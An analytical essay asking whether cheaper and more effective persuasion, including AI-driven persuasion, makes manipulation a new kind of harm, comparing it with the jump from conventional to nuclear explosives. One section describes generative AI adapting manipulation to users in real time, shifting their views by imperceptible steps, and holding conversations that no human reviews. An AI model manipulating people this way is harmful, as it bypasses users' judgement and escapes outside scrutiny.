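# Can a Large Gain in Efficiency Make Manipulation a New Kind of Harm? The Comparison with Nuclear Weapons and Explosives

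## What does it mean to say that manipulation has changed in kind?

Rulers, churches and companies have long made organised efforts to change people's minds, using monuments, pamphlets, posters, broadcasts and advertisements. Since about 2010 they have also used social media accounts run by software, messages tailored to individual readers and, more recently, AI systems that write and converse. Each new method made some part of the work cheaper or faster. Some writers on propaganda and on AI think these gains have produced, or soon will produce, a new kind of harm that needs new rules. Others think the gains have only made an old practice more efficient.

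*Can humanity survive digitally enhanced psychological warfare?* makes the comparison with nuclear weapons most plainly. The 2021 essay is by the Consilience Project, part of a nonprofit called the Civilization Research Institute. It is also known as *It's a MAD Information War*, after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could use its nuclear weapons without being destroyed itself. The project argues that with propaganda, as with the atomic bomb, "a difference in magnitude has become a difference in kind". It grants that digital campaigning is a natural extension of the propaganda American parties have always produced, but replies that the bomb extended earlier weapons programmes in the same sense.

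The essay predates AI systems that can hold a convincing conversation with the public. It draws mostly on the American elections of 2016 and 2020, and describes bots (accounts run by software), troll farms (offices whose staff post under false identities) and microtargeting (tailoring messages to small groups or individuals using data about them). Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll farm, employed hundreds of people, and one worker at a troll farm may run dozens or hundreds of fake accounts. One Russian account, Blacktivist, posed as a Black American activist and helped to organise protests in American cities, and users retweeted its posts millions of times. The Consilience Project also cited estimates that during the 2016 election Americans shared Russian propaganda hundreds of millions of times and bots probably produced almost a fifth of the American discussion on Twitter.

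These figures are counts of messages. They don't measure how many readers changed a vote or a belief, so they are much better evidence of volume than of power. The Consilience Project also did not estimate the size of the difference in magnitude or where the threshold lay. It described its most alarming scenario, in which virtual reality and forged video combine into persuasion that nobody can resist, as still science fiction. When Zak Stein of the project repeated the argument on The Jim Rutt Show that October, the host, an adviser to the project, suggested that existing tools might be comparable to the Hiroshima bomb and virtual reality to a future hydrogen bomb. The argument therefore contains two claims of quite different strength, one about tools already in use and one about tools that somebody may build.

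When earlier weapons, such as biological and atomic weapons, crossed thresholds of destructiveness, governments responded with regulation and international agreements. The Consilience Project argued that "information weapons of mass destruction" already exist, but that law-abiding politicians can use them without penalty because nobody has recognised them as such. It wanted rivals to give up their most powerful techniques together, because it thought an information arms race would end up destroying the shared trust that every side needs.

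### The threshold view and the continuity view

On this threshold view, a large enough gain in manipulative power produces a new kind of harm. The Consilience Project was not alone in holding it. Lin (2019) had warned of a "global information dystopia", and in *The Existential Threat From Cyber-enabled Information Warfare* he argued that such warfare is an existential threat in its own right, as well as aggravating the dangers of climate change and nuclear weapons.

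The continuity view holds that new persuasion technology does what propaganda and marketing always did, so existing concepts and defences suffice. The Consilience Project's own *Education, Propaganda, and How to Tell the Difference*, the second essay in the series, offers some support for this view. It describes how propagandists in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 printed tens of thousands of pamphlets and posters. They invented atrocities, published forged or leaked documents under false names, used plague to vilify whole populations and aimed shocking pictures at people who could not read. Similar tactics troubled observers of the 2016 election. In the podcast *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025), the researcher Alicia Wanless draws a similar parallel between 1625 and 2025.

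The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) cites the philosopher Robert Arrington, who argued that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips, who assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power. According to the entry, popular beliefs about subliminal advertising and hypnosis are almost certainly wild exaggerations. Someone who remembers these earlier alarms will want to see measured effects before accepting that the latest technique is different.

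However, the continuity view can hold even if AI is a good persuader. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes, without endorsing, the possibility that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will have a negligible marginal impact. Whole industries and academic fields have already refined persuasion, so a model may fail to improve on the best human messages. Even if it does, both sides of an argument can use it, and the effects may cancel out. This second reason would apply even to a very powerful tool, but it fits elections better than fraud, because usually no one is arguing against the fraudster.

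A defender of continuity can add that the law already has names for the wrongs involved. Using a chatbot to sell a fake investment is fraud, and a troll who poses as a local activist is an impostor, whatever software they use. On this view, governments should enforce existing rules, teach people to recognise deception, answer false messages and distrust requests for extraordinary powers. Wanless warns that frantic efforts to control information often do more harm than good. On the threshold view, more of the same will not be enough, and the natural options to consider are bans on particular techniques and agreements between rivals. The two programmes overlap in practice, since the Consilience Project also called for media literacy and better education. They disagree about whether the state should treat a means of communication as it treats a weapon. Doing so would give the state a serious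 power, and the threshold view might turn out to be wrong.

### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, such as pointing out to a colleague that the train is quicker than the bus. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, often without their noticing. A man who makes his partner doubt her own memory so that she will rely on his is manipulating her. Propaganda is organised persuasion of a large public on behalf of a state, party or cause, whether its content is true or false. It can be open about its source and purpose, as in the American army's recruiting poster where Uncle Sam points at the viewer and says that he wants *you*. The Consilience Project's definition requires that a political group designs the material to cause political action, and the project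 notes that the same wording fits advertising if a company replaces the political group and buying replaces political action.

The border between manipulation and honest persuasion is harder to draw than these examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three main approaches and the difficulties of each. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. Requiring it to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are open but which most people call manipulative. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The second approach treats manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's deception of Othello but also leaves out nagging and peer pressure. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging,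 but most of its proponents apply it to only some manipulation, because a trick need not involve pressure.

Real cases also mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. They find the distinction important in theory but hard to maintain in practice. Jones and Bergen similarly note that a selection of facts can mislead even when every statement is true.

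This difficulty also affects the dispute about thresholds, because much of the material that alarmed the Consilience Project was true. The emails that Russian intelligence stole and published in 2016 were not simply forgeries. Many readers found Blacktivist's posts articulate and valid, and the deception was about who wrote them. A definition of manipulation that covers only false content would exclude both cases. One that counts any appeal to emotion would include most ordinary campaigning, which would make the continuity view true almost by definition. Jones and Bergen expect that people and AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will use a mixture of honest and manipulative means, so evidence of a gain in persuasion is not necessarily evidence of a gain in manipulation.

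### Five ways to be more efficient

The efficiency of persuasion is the change in belief or behaviour obtained per unit of money, labour or time. Suppose that a leaflet costs 10 cents to print and deliver, and that it changes the mind of one reader in a thousand. Each changed mind then costs $100:

cost per changed mind = cost per exposure ÷ effect per exposure = $0.10 ÷ 0.001 = $100

Either halving the leaflet's cost or doubling its effect brings the figure down to $50. The campaign manager has no reason to care which happened, but the reader does, because only doubling the effect makes the leaflet harder to resist. "More efficient" can refer to at least five quantities.

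- *Effect per exposure* is the change that one message or conversation produces in a person who meets it. Television showed millions of people the same programme and could not register how each of them reacted, whereas an AI system can adjust its approach to a user's replies as they arrive. Such tailoring need not achieve much: some of the studies that Jones and Bergen review found that microtargeting gives only a limited advantage.
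- *Cost per exposure* is the price of putting a message in front of one person. A language model can lower it without being any more convincing than a human writer, and Jones and Bergen accordingly treat rate and cost as independent of effectiveness.
- *The number of people reached* is what the Consilience Project's figures on shared posts bear on most directly. This quantity has a ceiling. A campaign that already reaches a whole population can grow only by reaching the same people more often.
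- *Speed* covers both the delivery of a message and its revision. Broadcasters fixed their schedules weeks ahead and learned about their audiences from vague surveys. An online advertiser can show two versions of a slogan to different users and quickly keep the one that draws more clicks.
- *The number of actors able to do it* depends heavily on cost. Edward Bernays, the founder of public relations, wrote in 1928 that the power to shape mass opinion tended to concentrate in few hands because of the expense, a passage that appears in the Consilience Project's *The End of Propaganda*. By the 2010s people in one small Macedonian city could flood the United States with disinformation and make large profits from it.

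These quantities can move in opposite directions. In the same essay, the Consilience Project argued that centralised government campaigns, which had once unified the American public, now tend to backfire because every counter-message can spread as easily as the original. If so, the effect of an official campaign has fallen while the number of actors has risen. This is compatible with the organisation's description of propaganda as a weapon of mass destruction if the damage comes from all the campaigns together, whether or not any of them succeeds. But it weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons, since an atomic bomb does its harm by working as its makers intended.

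### A question of fact and a question of concepts

Part of the dispute is therefore the factual question of how much each of the five quantities has grown. Experiments can measure the effect of a message, and prices and head counts can settle much about the other quantities. A difference in degree means more or less of the same thing, while a difference in kind calls for different concepts, rules or defences, not only more of the old ones. The other part of the dispute is the conceptual question of what growth, in which quantity, would create that need.

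Someone who accepts the first part need not accept the second. They might agree that the cost of a persuasive message has fallen a thousandfold and still think that the laws on fraud and elections cover every such message. Conversely, El-Sayed and colleagues see a "new risk profile" in generative AI without relying on any particular figure for its power. They give three reasons: a system can adapt its manipulation to the user's answers in real time, a long relationship allows it to shift someone's views in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast number of conversations. The last reason directly concerns defences, because a rival party cannot reply to a private conversation it never sees, as it could to a poster on a wall.

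Writers also disagree about which boundary manipulation would have to cross to change in kind. Philosophers distinguish ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. There would be a strong case for calling a technology new in kind if it moved people from the first to the second, as the virtual-reality scenario of 2021 imagines. The Consilience Project went further in a later essay in its series, claiming that social media had already crossed from persuasion into coercion, in the legal sense of "undue influence" over a person's mind. El-Sayed and colleagues reserve "coercion" for threats and other irresistible incentives, and by their definition most influence on social media would still be persuasion. Both boundaries concern what happens to one person,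 whereas the comparison with mass destruction concerns a whole society, which might suffer badly even if no individual in it had lost the ability to resist.

A danger can be new and serious without being a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* on information warfare says that it poses several new challenges but is not warfare in any sense that the laws of war or the United Nations Charter recognise. The witness preferred to call it adversarial psychological manipulation over the internet, partly because the word "warfare" suggests a central role for the Department of Defense, which he thought was poorly placed to deal with the threat comprehensively.

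## How can a difference in degree become a difference in kind?

The Consilience Project drew on an old idea when it wrote that a difference in magnitude had become a difference in kind. Philosophers have discussed the idea for two centuries, mostly with examples unrelated to weapons. It is easy to abuse because a writer can apply it to almost anything that has grown. It needs an explanation of how the growth produces the change, and there are at least four such explanations.

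### Hegel, Engels and Anderson

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel used the word "measure" for the way a thing's quality depends on its quantity staying within a certain range. His main example, in *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, is water, which can get warmer or colder and stay liquid, but at some point turns into steam or ice. He thought that practical life works similarly. A household can spend a little more or less without harm, but past some point spending less becomes avarice and spending more becomes prodigality. A state of four million people can gain or lose a few thousand and keep its constitution, but the constitution of a small Swiss canton does not suit a large kingdom.

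Hegel, in *Science of Logic*, used the term "nodal line" for a pattern in which stretches of gradual change are interrupted by changes of quality. He warned that gradualness does not explain these changes. Water warms by degrees, but it passes from one state to another in a leap. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, objected that Hegel assumed without argument that changing a thing's quantity far enough destroys its nature. Hegel conceded that a rock or a river is not tied to any definite size. Growth alone therefore does not guarantee a change in kind.

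Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned Hegel's observation into a general law. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), he cited a series of acids in which adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms makes a different substance each time. Formic acid boils at 100 °C, acetic acid at 118 °C and propionic acid at 140 °C. Someone interested only in boiling points would see a fairly smooth series, even though acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is the only one of the three suitable for salad dressing.

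Engels's last example came from Napoleon, who reported that two Mamelukes, superb but undisciplined horsemen, were more than a match for three French cavalrymen, while 1,000 Frenchmen invariably beat 1,500 Mamelukes. This example includes a cause for the reversal, which is that discipline matters far more in a large formation than in single combat, where it helps little.

The philosopher Eugen Dühring mocked Marx for believing that Hegel's law requires a sum of money to become capital merely by growing. Engels replied that Dühring had the argument backwards. Marx had first calculated, on his own assumptions about wages and hours, that an employer needs eight workers in order to live twice as well as one of them and reinvest half the surplus. He remarked only afterwards that the result agreed with Hegel. Anyone who applies the law to manipulation also has to show first that a particular increase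 matters, because the law can't show this. In *Dialectics of Nature* Engels predicted that critics who had called the law mystical would next call it trivial. They would have had a point, since the law requires some change of quantity behind every change of quality but doesn't specify which increases will produce one.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea a more careful form in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could simply extrapolate from a few particles to a great many. His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms that turns itself inside out, or inverts, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate,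 and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. All these molecules obey the same laws, but a chemist can treat the sugar, unlike ammonia, as having a fixed left- or right-handed shape.

Anderson doubted that this physics offered a useful parallel to the complexity of cultures, but he ended *More Is Different* with an exchange between two novelists. Fitzgerald tells Hemingway that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money, which is a fair summary of the continuity view.

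### Feedback passes a tipping point

Suppose that each person who comes to believe a rumour convinces R others on average. The first believer convinces R people, they convince R² more between them, and so on:

total believers = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), while R is below 1

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A 10 percent increase in R therefore raises the total from 2 to only about 2.2 when R starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 when R starts at 0.9. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and only the size of the audience limits the total. Real chains slow down as believers meet more people who already believe. Because R is an average, a chain can also die out early by chance even when R is above 1.

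If each believer tells 30 people and convinces 3 per cent of them, R is 0.9. If the rumour becomes slightly more convincing and 3.4 per cent believe it, R rises to 1.02. No listener could detect that difference. But a campaign that pays for ten times as many messages only starts ten times as many chains, which multiplies the result by ten and does not change R.

The right defence also changes at the tipping point. While R is below 1, stopping half the people who start rumours halves the number of believers. Above 1, a single starter can be enough to spread a rumour widely, so the authorities have to make people less likely to believe it or pass it on. A nuclear chain reaction likewise grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission.

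Financial markets provide a milder case. *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (Maner, 1999) describes 11 September 1986, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 86.61 points. Traders' computers scanned for small gaps between the prices of shares and of contracts to buy them later. Many computers detected the same gap at once, and the resulting sales lowered prices, which ordinary investors noticed and sold too. Anyone could have done the arithmetic on a scratch pad, but the opportunity would have gone before they finished.

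Many analysts believed that the computers had accelerated the fall, but not that they had started it. The head of the New York Stock Exchange thought that such trading amplified movements in an unsettled market by perhaps as much as 20 per cent. In the formula above, that corresponds to an R of about 0.17, which means there was some feedback but it was far below the tipping point.

### A constraint disappears

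A constraint is a limit, such as cost, labour or time, that used to keep a harm small without anyone having to forbid it. Maner imagines a bank's programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own, which earns him $6,000 a year. A dishonest clerk could have done the same by hand, but the labour would have cost far more than the theft brought in.

The thief loses $100 a month if each transfer costs him 0.6 cents, and gains $100 a month if it costs 0.4 cents. The fall in cost from a dollar to 0.6 cents therefore produces no thefts, while the much smaller fall to 0.4 cents makes the crime worth committing. A technology can get cheaper for years with no visible harm, and observers who extrapolate from those years will wrongly expect further falls in cost to be harmless too. The scheme also defeats the old defence of victims noticing and complaining, because each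 owner loses only six cents a year and has no reason to look into it.

Records of people's behaviour have a similar history. Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, points out that a company could always have recorded all its sales or filmed its employees' every movement, but this would have been difficult and expensive until computers made much of the recording effortless. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick give the example of looking up somebody you have just met. People always asked around about new acquaintances, but a computer lets them find out so much more that the ethics of doing it may change. There was less need for a rule against snooping when its difficulty and expense protected people, and some American judges have reasoned this way about police tracking.

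Losing a constraint does harm only if somebody wants to do the harmful thing and nothing else stops them. Johnson also notes that the internet made it easier, quicker and cheaper to talk to colleagues abroad, a change that most of them probably welcomed.

### The thing takes on a new role

For years American television networks used computers to report election results faster. In 1984 they announced the winner of the presidential election while people were still voting in more than half the states. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor used this example to show how a tool can transform the activity it serves. A projection that appears before the polls close may influence who votes, and so becomes part of the election as well as news about it. The question then changed from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is. Moor thought the projections probably affected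 voting, but he gave no measurement of the effect. Even without one, a legislator might want a rule about when projections can be announced, which nobody had needed when counting took all night.

Hegel's canton is an older example of this. A meeting of all the citizens can govern a village but not a country of millions, even if every citizen behaves sensibly. The change in shopping is less obvious. Johnson observes that a customer who pays an automated business for goods also creates a lasting record, which the business can combine with other records into a profile of that customer. Rules about prices and faulty goods still apply to the sale, but they were not written to cover the profile.

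### People draw a line by convention

In many countries people may vote from the age of 18. The law treats them differently from that birthday on, although their judgement is much the same as it was the day before. *Hegel's Theory of Measure*, by the legal scholar David Carlson, gives a less tidy example. A legislature can make its zoning rules stricter and still be zoning, but at some point it is taking the owner's property without compensation. Somebody has to decide where that point lies, because no feature of the land marks it.

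Only some conventions reflect a real difference. A voting age of 17 or 19 would be defensible, but one of 5 or 50 would not, because age is a rough proxy for maturity. Which side of the road people drive on, one of Johnson's examples, matters much less as long as they all keep to the same side.

A legal ban can easily create a difference in kind, but it gives the threshold view little support. Governments could forbid a class of persuasive techniques, as they have forbidden some weapons, and those techniques would then be different in law, but the ban would not be evidence that they had become more harmful. Anyone who wants such a ban still has to explain why the line belongs there, and the explanation will probably appeal to feedback, a lost constraint or a new role.

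### The problem of the heap

The sorites, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for "heap", seems to cast doubt on every threshold. Taking one grain from a heap of wheat leaves a heap, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. By the same reasoning, cutting the cost of a message by a hundredth of a cent never turns ordinary persuasion into something new, so no number of such cuts can do so, and there is no real threshold.

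Hegel discussed both the heap and the man who loses his hairs one at a time. In the *Science of Logic*, he replies that people who answer "no" at each step forget the repetition. Individually insignificant losses add up, until "the head is bald, the purse is empty". This is better than his suggestion in the *Encyclopedia* that a single additional grain makes the heap, since nobody could say which grain it was. Without a decisive grain, there are borderline cases, but one grain is still clearly not a heap and a million grains in a pile clearly are.

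Anderson quotes the physicist Victor Weisskopf as saying, of two styles of research, that such distinctions "are not unambiguous, but they are clear in most cases". The same is true of Anderson's own molecules. Ammonia turns inside out and sugar, for practical purposes, does not, but it would be hard to name the exact weight at which molecules stop doing so.

The puzzle also proves too much, because its reasoning works in either direction. Someone who starts with one grain and adds others can argue just as well that no number of grains makes a heap. A defender of continuity who relies on the puzzle will therefore have trouble answering an opponent who reasons in reverse. The opponent can start with an imaginary technique that nobody could resist, weaken it by imperceptible steps, and conclude that a leaflet is a weapon of mass destruction.

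Some thresholds are exact. The formula for the rumour changes character at R = 1, Maner's theft becomes profitable when a transfer costs less than half a cent, and polling stations close at a stated time. In these cases one small step can matter, although a researcher may be unable to measure R well enough to know which side of 1 it is on. Hegel's thrift and avarice, by contrast, have no sharp boundary between them. Manipulation might have either kind of threshold. If its threshold is vague, present technology could fall in the range where well-informed people can reasonably disagree. The reply to the puzzle leaves the threshold view possible but gives no reason to think it true.

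### An earlier version of the dispute

From the 1980s onwards, philosophers argued about whether computers raise unique moral problems. Moor started from the "policy vacuum", which arises when computers let people do things for which there are no rules, or only inadequate ones. Often people are also unsure how to classify what is involved. A program, for example, might be an expression of an idea, which copyright would protect, a process, which a patent would protect, or an algorithm that nobody can own.

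Moor argued that computers were revolutionary because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. He denied that low cost made them revolutionary, since pencils are also cheap and abundant, or that being small, fast and powerful was enough, since a good electric can opener is too. Low cost and speed only helped logical malleability to spread.

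Maner argued for the stronger claim that computers create entirely new ethical issues, as well as transforming old ones. To test whether an issue was new, he looked for a satisfactory analogy, one involving a machine other than a computer that let people carry over their moral intuitions. In September 1989 a hospital computer system in Washington broke down because it counted the days since the start of 1900, and the count had reached 32,768, one more than the system could store. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but it goes back to zero and the brakes still work. Maner found no other machine that failed the way the computer did and concluded that the issue was new.

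By then he no longer believed that problems deserve special status if computers merely aggravate them. Yet two of his eight examples, the share trading and the half-cent theft, depend on computers being extremely fast and cheap. These examples look more like differences in degree with large consequences than like a separate category.

Johnson proposed instead that computers produce "new species of traditional moral issues". These issues always involve familiar matters such as privacy, harm and property, but have a new feature that makes the old norms hard to apply. Ownership is an old problem, for instance, but a thief can copy software without depriving the owner of it. Johnson did not think anyone could extend the old rules mechanically. The privacy people expect for an email, for example, depends on whether they think of it as a letter, a postcard or a telephone call. She argued that policy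 makers helped make software what it is by deciding how the law would treat it.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, labelled Maner's approach radical and Johnson's conservative, and criticised both. They found none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique, and added that a unique topic would not automatically require a unique discipline. Course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, report a related point from the philosopher Herman Tavani, that a technology can be unique without raising any unique ethical issue. Against Johnson, Floridi and Sanders objected that the talk of species leaves the main question open, because a new species may differ from its ancestors trivially or so much that the old approach fails. Their own solution was an "information ethics" that counts damage to information itself as a harm, which is a much broader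 theory than is needed to decide what to do about a dishonest programmer.

That programmer appears in both Moor's and Maner's papers. In Moor's version he diverts the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounds off interest, which Moor calls "an ordinary case of stealing". Maner writes of his own version that "we seem to have invented a kind of stealing that requires no taking". They largely agree about the facts. The concept of theft fits well enough, but the defence has to change, because customers won't notice the loss and the bank must inspect the program or its accounts. Moor makes this point when he asks what policy would best detect such abuse. If we ask only whether a wrong is unique, we may overlook that an old wrong can need a new defence.

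The continuity view is open to the same criticism. It may be right that a chatbot selling a fake investment commits fraud, but that doesn't settle whether the police can find the fraud by the usual methods. Maner's test is also a problem for the case for novelty, because he treated the lack of a good analogy as the sign of something new, while the Consilience Project argues for novelty with an analogy and borrows its remedies from arms control. Its approach is closer to Johnson's view that people facing an unfamiliar case have to choose the most suitable familiar one. Whether the atomic bomb is a suitable choice depends on what was new about the bomb.

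## What did nuclear weapons change that more explosive could not?

Ordinary bombs could already destroy cities by 1945. In ten days that March, American bombers burned 31 square miles of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe, whereas the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed about 6 square miles in total. These figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's assessment of its bombing. An argument that the atomic bomb was different in kind therefore has to rest on something other than its ability to destroy a city.

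### Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

The bomb's clearest advantage was its power for its weight. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, part of the research group AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in technology, compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Early explosives all scored around 1 to 3. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed a little under five tons and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so it scored more than 4,000. If explosives had kept improving at their earlier exponential rate, they would have taken about 7,000 more years to reach that figure. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

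The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that nuclear fuels hold about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram, with nothing in between. Grace adds that engineers could not easily have started with a weak nuclear weapon, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. A reader objected that the United States later built one, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But even that weapon was very powerful for its weight, so there was still a gap between nuclear and chemical explosives.

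The cost of the explosion is a different matter. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot whether he knew the price of the bomb. The pilot said about $25 million, and the admiral told him to see that they got their money's worth. AI Impacts used this anecdote to estimate the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more bomb once the factories existed. For the average cost, it divided the whole price of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, by the yield of the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests. In 2014 dollars:

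marginal cost = $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons ≈ $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent

average cost = $20 billion ÷ 180,000 tons ≈ $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average | $111,000 |
| 3,000 American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

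The estimates are rough. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive filling, which may have been a small part of a finished bomb's cost. The $400 figure assumes that all 3,000 weapons would be new and yield 50,000 tons each, although some were apparently refurbishments, and at least one design was weaker than the bomb it replaced. AI Impacts concludes only that the first nuclear weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar. If the later estimate is even roughly right, a large improvement came decades after Hiroshima.

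### One bomber in place of 210

A ton of TNT equivalent is also a poor measure of destruction. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows only with the cube root of its energy, so the area wrecked grows with the two-thirds power:

area wrecked by one 20,000-ton explosion ≈ 20,000^(2/3) ≈ 740 times the area wrecked by one ton

Twenty thousand one-ton bombs, if crews could space them perfectly, would wreck 20,000 times the area that one does. A single explosion with the same total yield would wreck less, because it wastes most of its energy on buildings it would have flattened anyway and on the air above them.

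This helps to explain why the Survey estimated that far less than 20,000 tons of ordinary bombs would be needed to match Hiroshima. Its report *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* gives a figure of 2,100 tons, mostly incendiaries, carried by 210 B-29 bombers. (The Survey's summary report gives 220 bombers.) The first report also compares the atomic attacks with the Tokyo fire raid of 9 March 1945, the most destructive of the ordinary raids, and with the average of 93 attacks on Japanese cities.

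| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo | Average of 93 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bombs | 1 atomic | 1 atomic | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Killed per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

At the price of TNT above, 2,100 tons of explosive would have cost about $22 million in 2014 dollars, a fifteenth of the marginal cost of the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that the comparison might look different if it included the planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. It is not obvious that including them would change the comparison for Japan in 1945. The US lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties during the March fire raids. At that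 rate, a raid by 210 bombers would have lost about three, and three B-29s cost less than a tenth as much as the atomic bomb. However, this counts only the lost planes, and the US also had to pay to build, base and man the other 207.

As with persuasion, the bomb's efficiency depends on whether one counts money, labour or time. The gain per dollar was doubtful at first, but the gain in labour was enormous, since one bomber crew did the work of 210 crews with conventional bombs. If all 210 bombers had carried atomic bombs, they could have destroyed 210 cities the size of Hiroshima.

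The atomic attacks also killed more people per square mile destroyed, even though the part of Tokyo that burned was nearly four times as densely populated as Hiroshima. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* attributes this to the combined effects of heat, blast and gamma rays. Surprise must have contributed too. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report, the authorities in Hiroshima had sounded the all-clear because they saw so few planes, and people had not taken shelter. Nagasaki had tunnels with room for roughly 100,000 people, but only about 400 were inside, and all of them survived except those near the entrances. Part of the difference in deaths therefore came from how few planes there were, and people would probably take a single plane more seriously next time.

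### Brodie on the concentration of violence

Within months of Hiroshima, the American political scientist Bernard Brodie accepted that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively as an atomic bomb. In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), he thought the essential change was that the bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". People who had thought it horrible for a war to last four or five years now had to imagine one that lasted a few days.

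This claim applies better to countries than to cities. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that a conventional raid on Yokohama destroyed 47 per cent of the city in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 of its 900,000 people. Bombers could already wreck one city very quickly, but they could not wreck all of a country's cities at once because each raid used up a large part of the force.

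The length of a bombing campaign had given defenders time to wear down the attacking air force, disperse their factories, move people out of the cities and build up their own war industry. Suppose they shot down 10 per cent of the bombers in each raid and the attacker could not replace them. After ten raids only 35 of every 100 bombers would be left, and after twenty only 12, so even a fairly weak defence could win a long campaign. In an atomic attack, a defence that shot down 90 of 100 bombers in the only raid of the war could still fail, because the other ten could destroy ten cities. Brodie made the same point when he wrote that a country might shoot down nine of every ten planes and still lose its cities.

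He drew two conclusions about military policy. The first was that a country would have to fight with the soldiers it had already trained and the weapons it had already made. The United States had converted its industry to war production after entering the Second World War, but a country whose cities were under atomic attack would have no time to do so. He called the habit of planning for a slow expansion "pre-atomic thinking".

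Brodie also concluded that armed forces, whose main purpose had been to win wars, would now have to prevent them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors and said that surprise was intrinsic to it. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A government that expected to lose its own cities, even some days later, would gain little from striking first, and it did not have to be certain of retaliation to be deterred. He therefore wanted the United States to hide its bombs and their carriers in scattered underground sites, where they could survive an attack.

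### Schelling's ice pick

Twenty years later, the economist Thomas Schelling took the argument further in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966). He wrote that against people who can't defend themselves, nuclear weapons can do little that somebody could not do with an ice pick. He therefore rejected the common claim that humans now had, for the first time, the power to destroy most of their own species. Japan was defenceless by August 1945. The United States could probably have killed its whole population without nuclear weapons, using conventional bombs, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, the deliberate spread of disease, and could have afforded to do so.

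The United States had no reason to exterminate the Japanese after defeating them in the 1940s. Schelling thought that even with a reason, Americans would not have persisted, because their fury would have faded after the victory and a great many of them would have had to keep killing in cold blood for a long time. He could imagine his country destroying 200 million Russians in a war in the 1960s, but not 80 million Japanese in the 1940s, because nuclear weapons would let it kill the Russians in a moment.

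Slowness had therefore limited the harm, though never reliably. As Schelling conceded, the governments that went to war in 1914 had four years to reconsider and kept fighting. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. So Schelling's claim is best read as one about likelihood, since slow killing gives people many chances to stop and they sometimes do.

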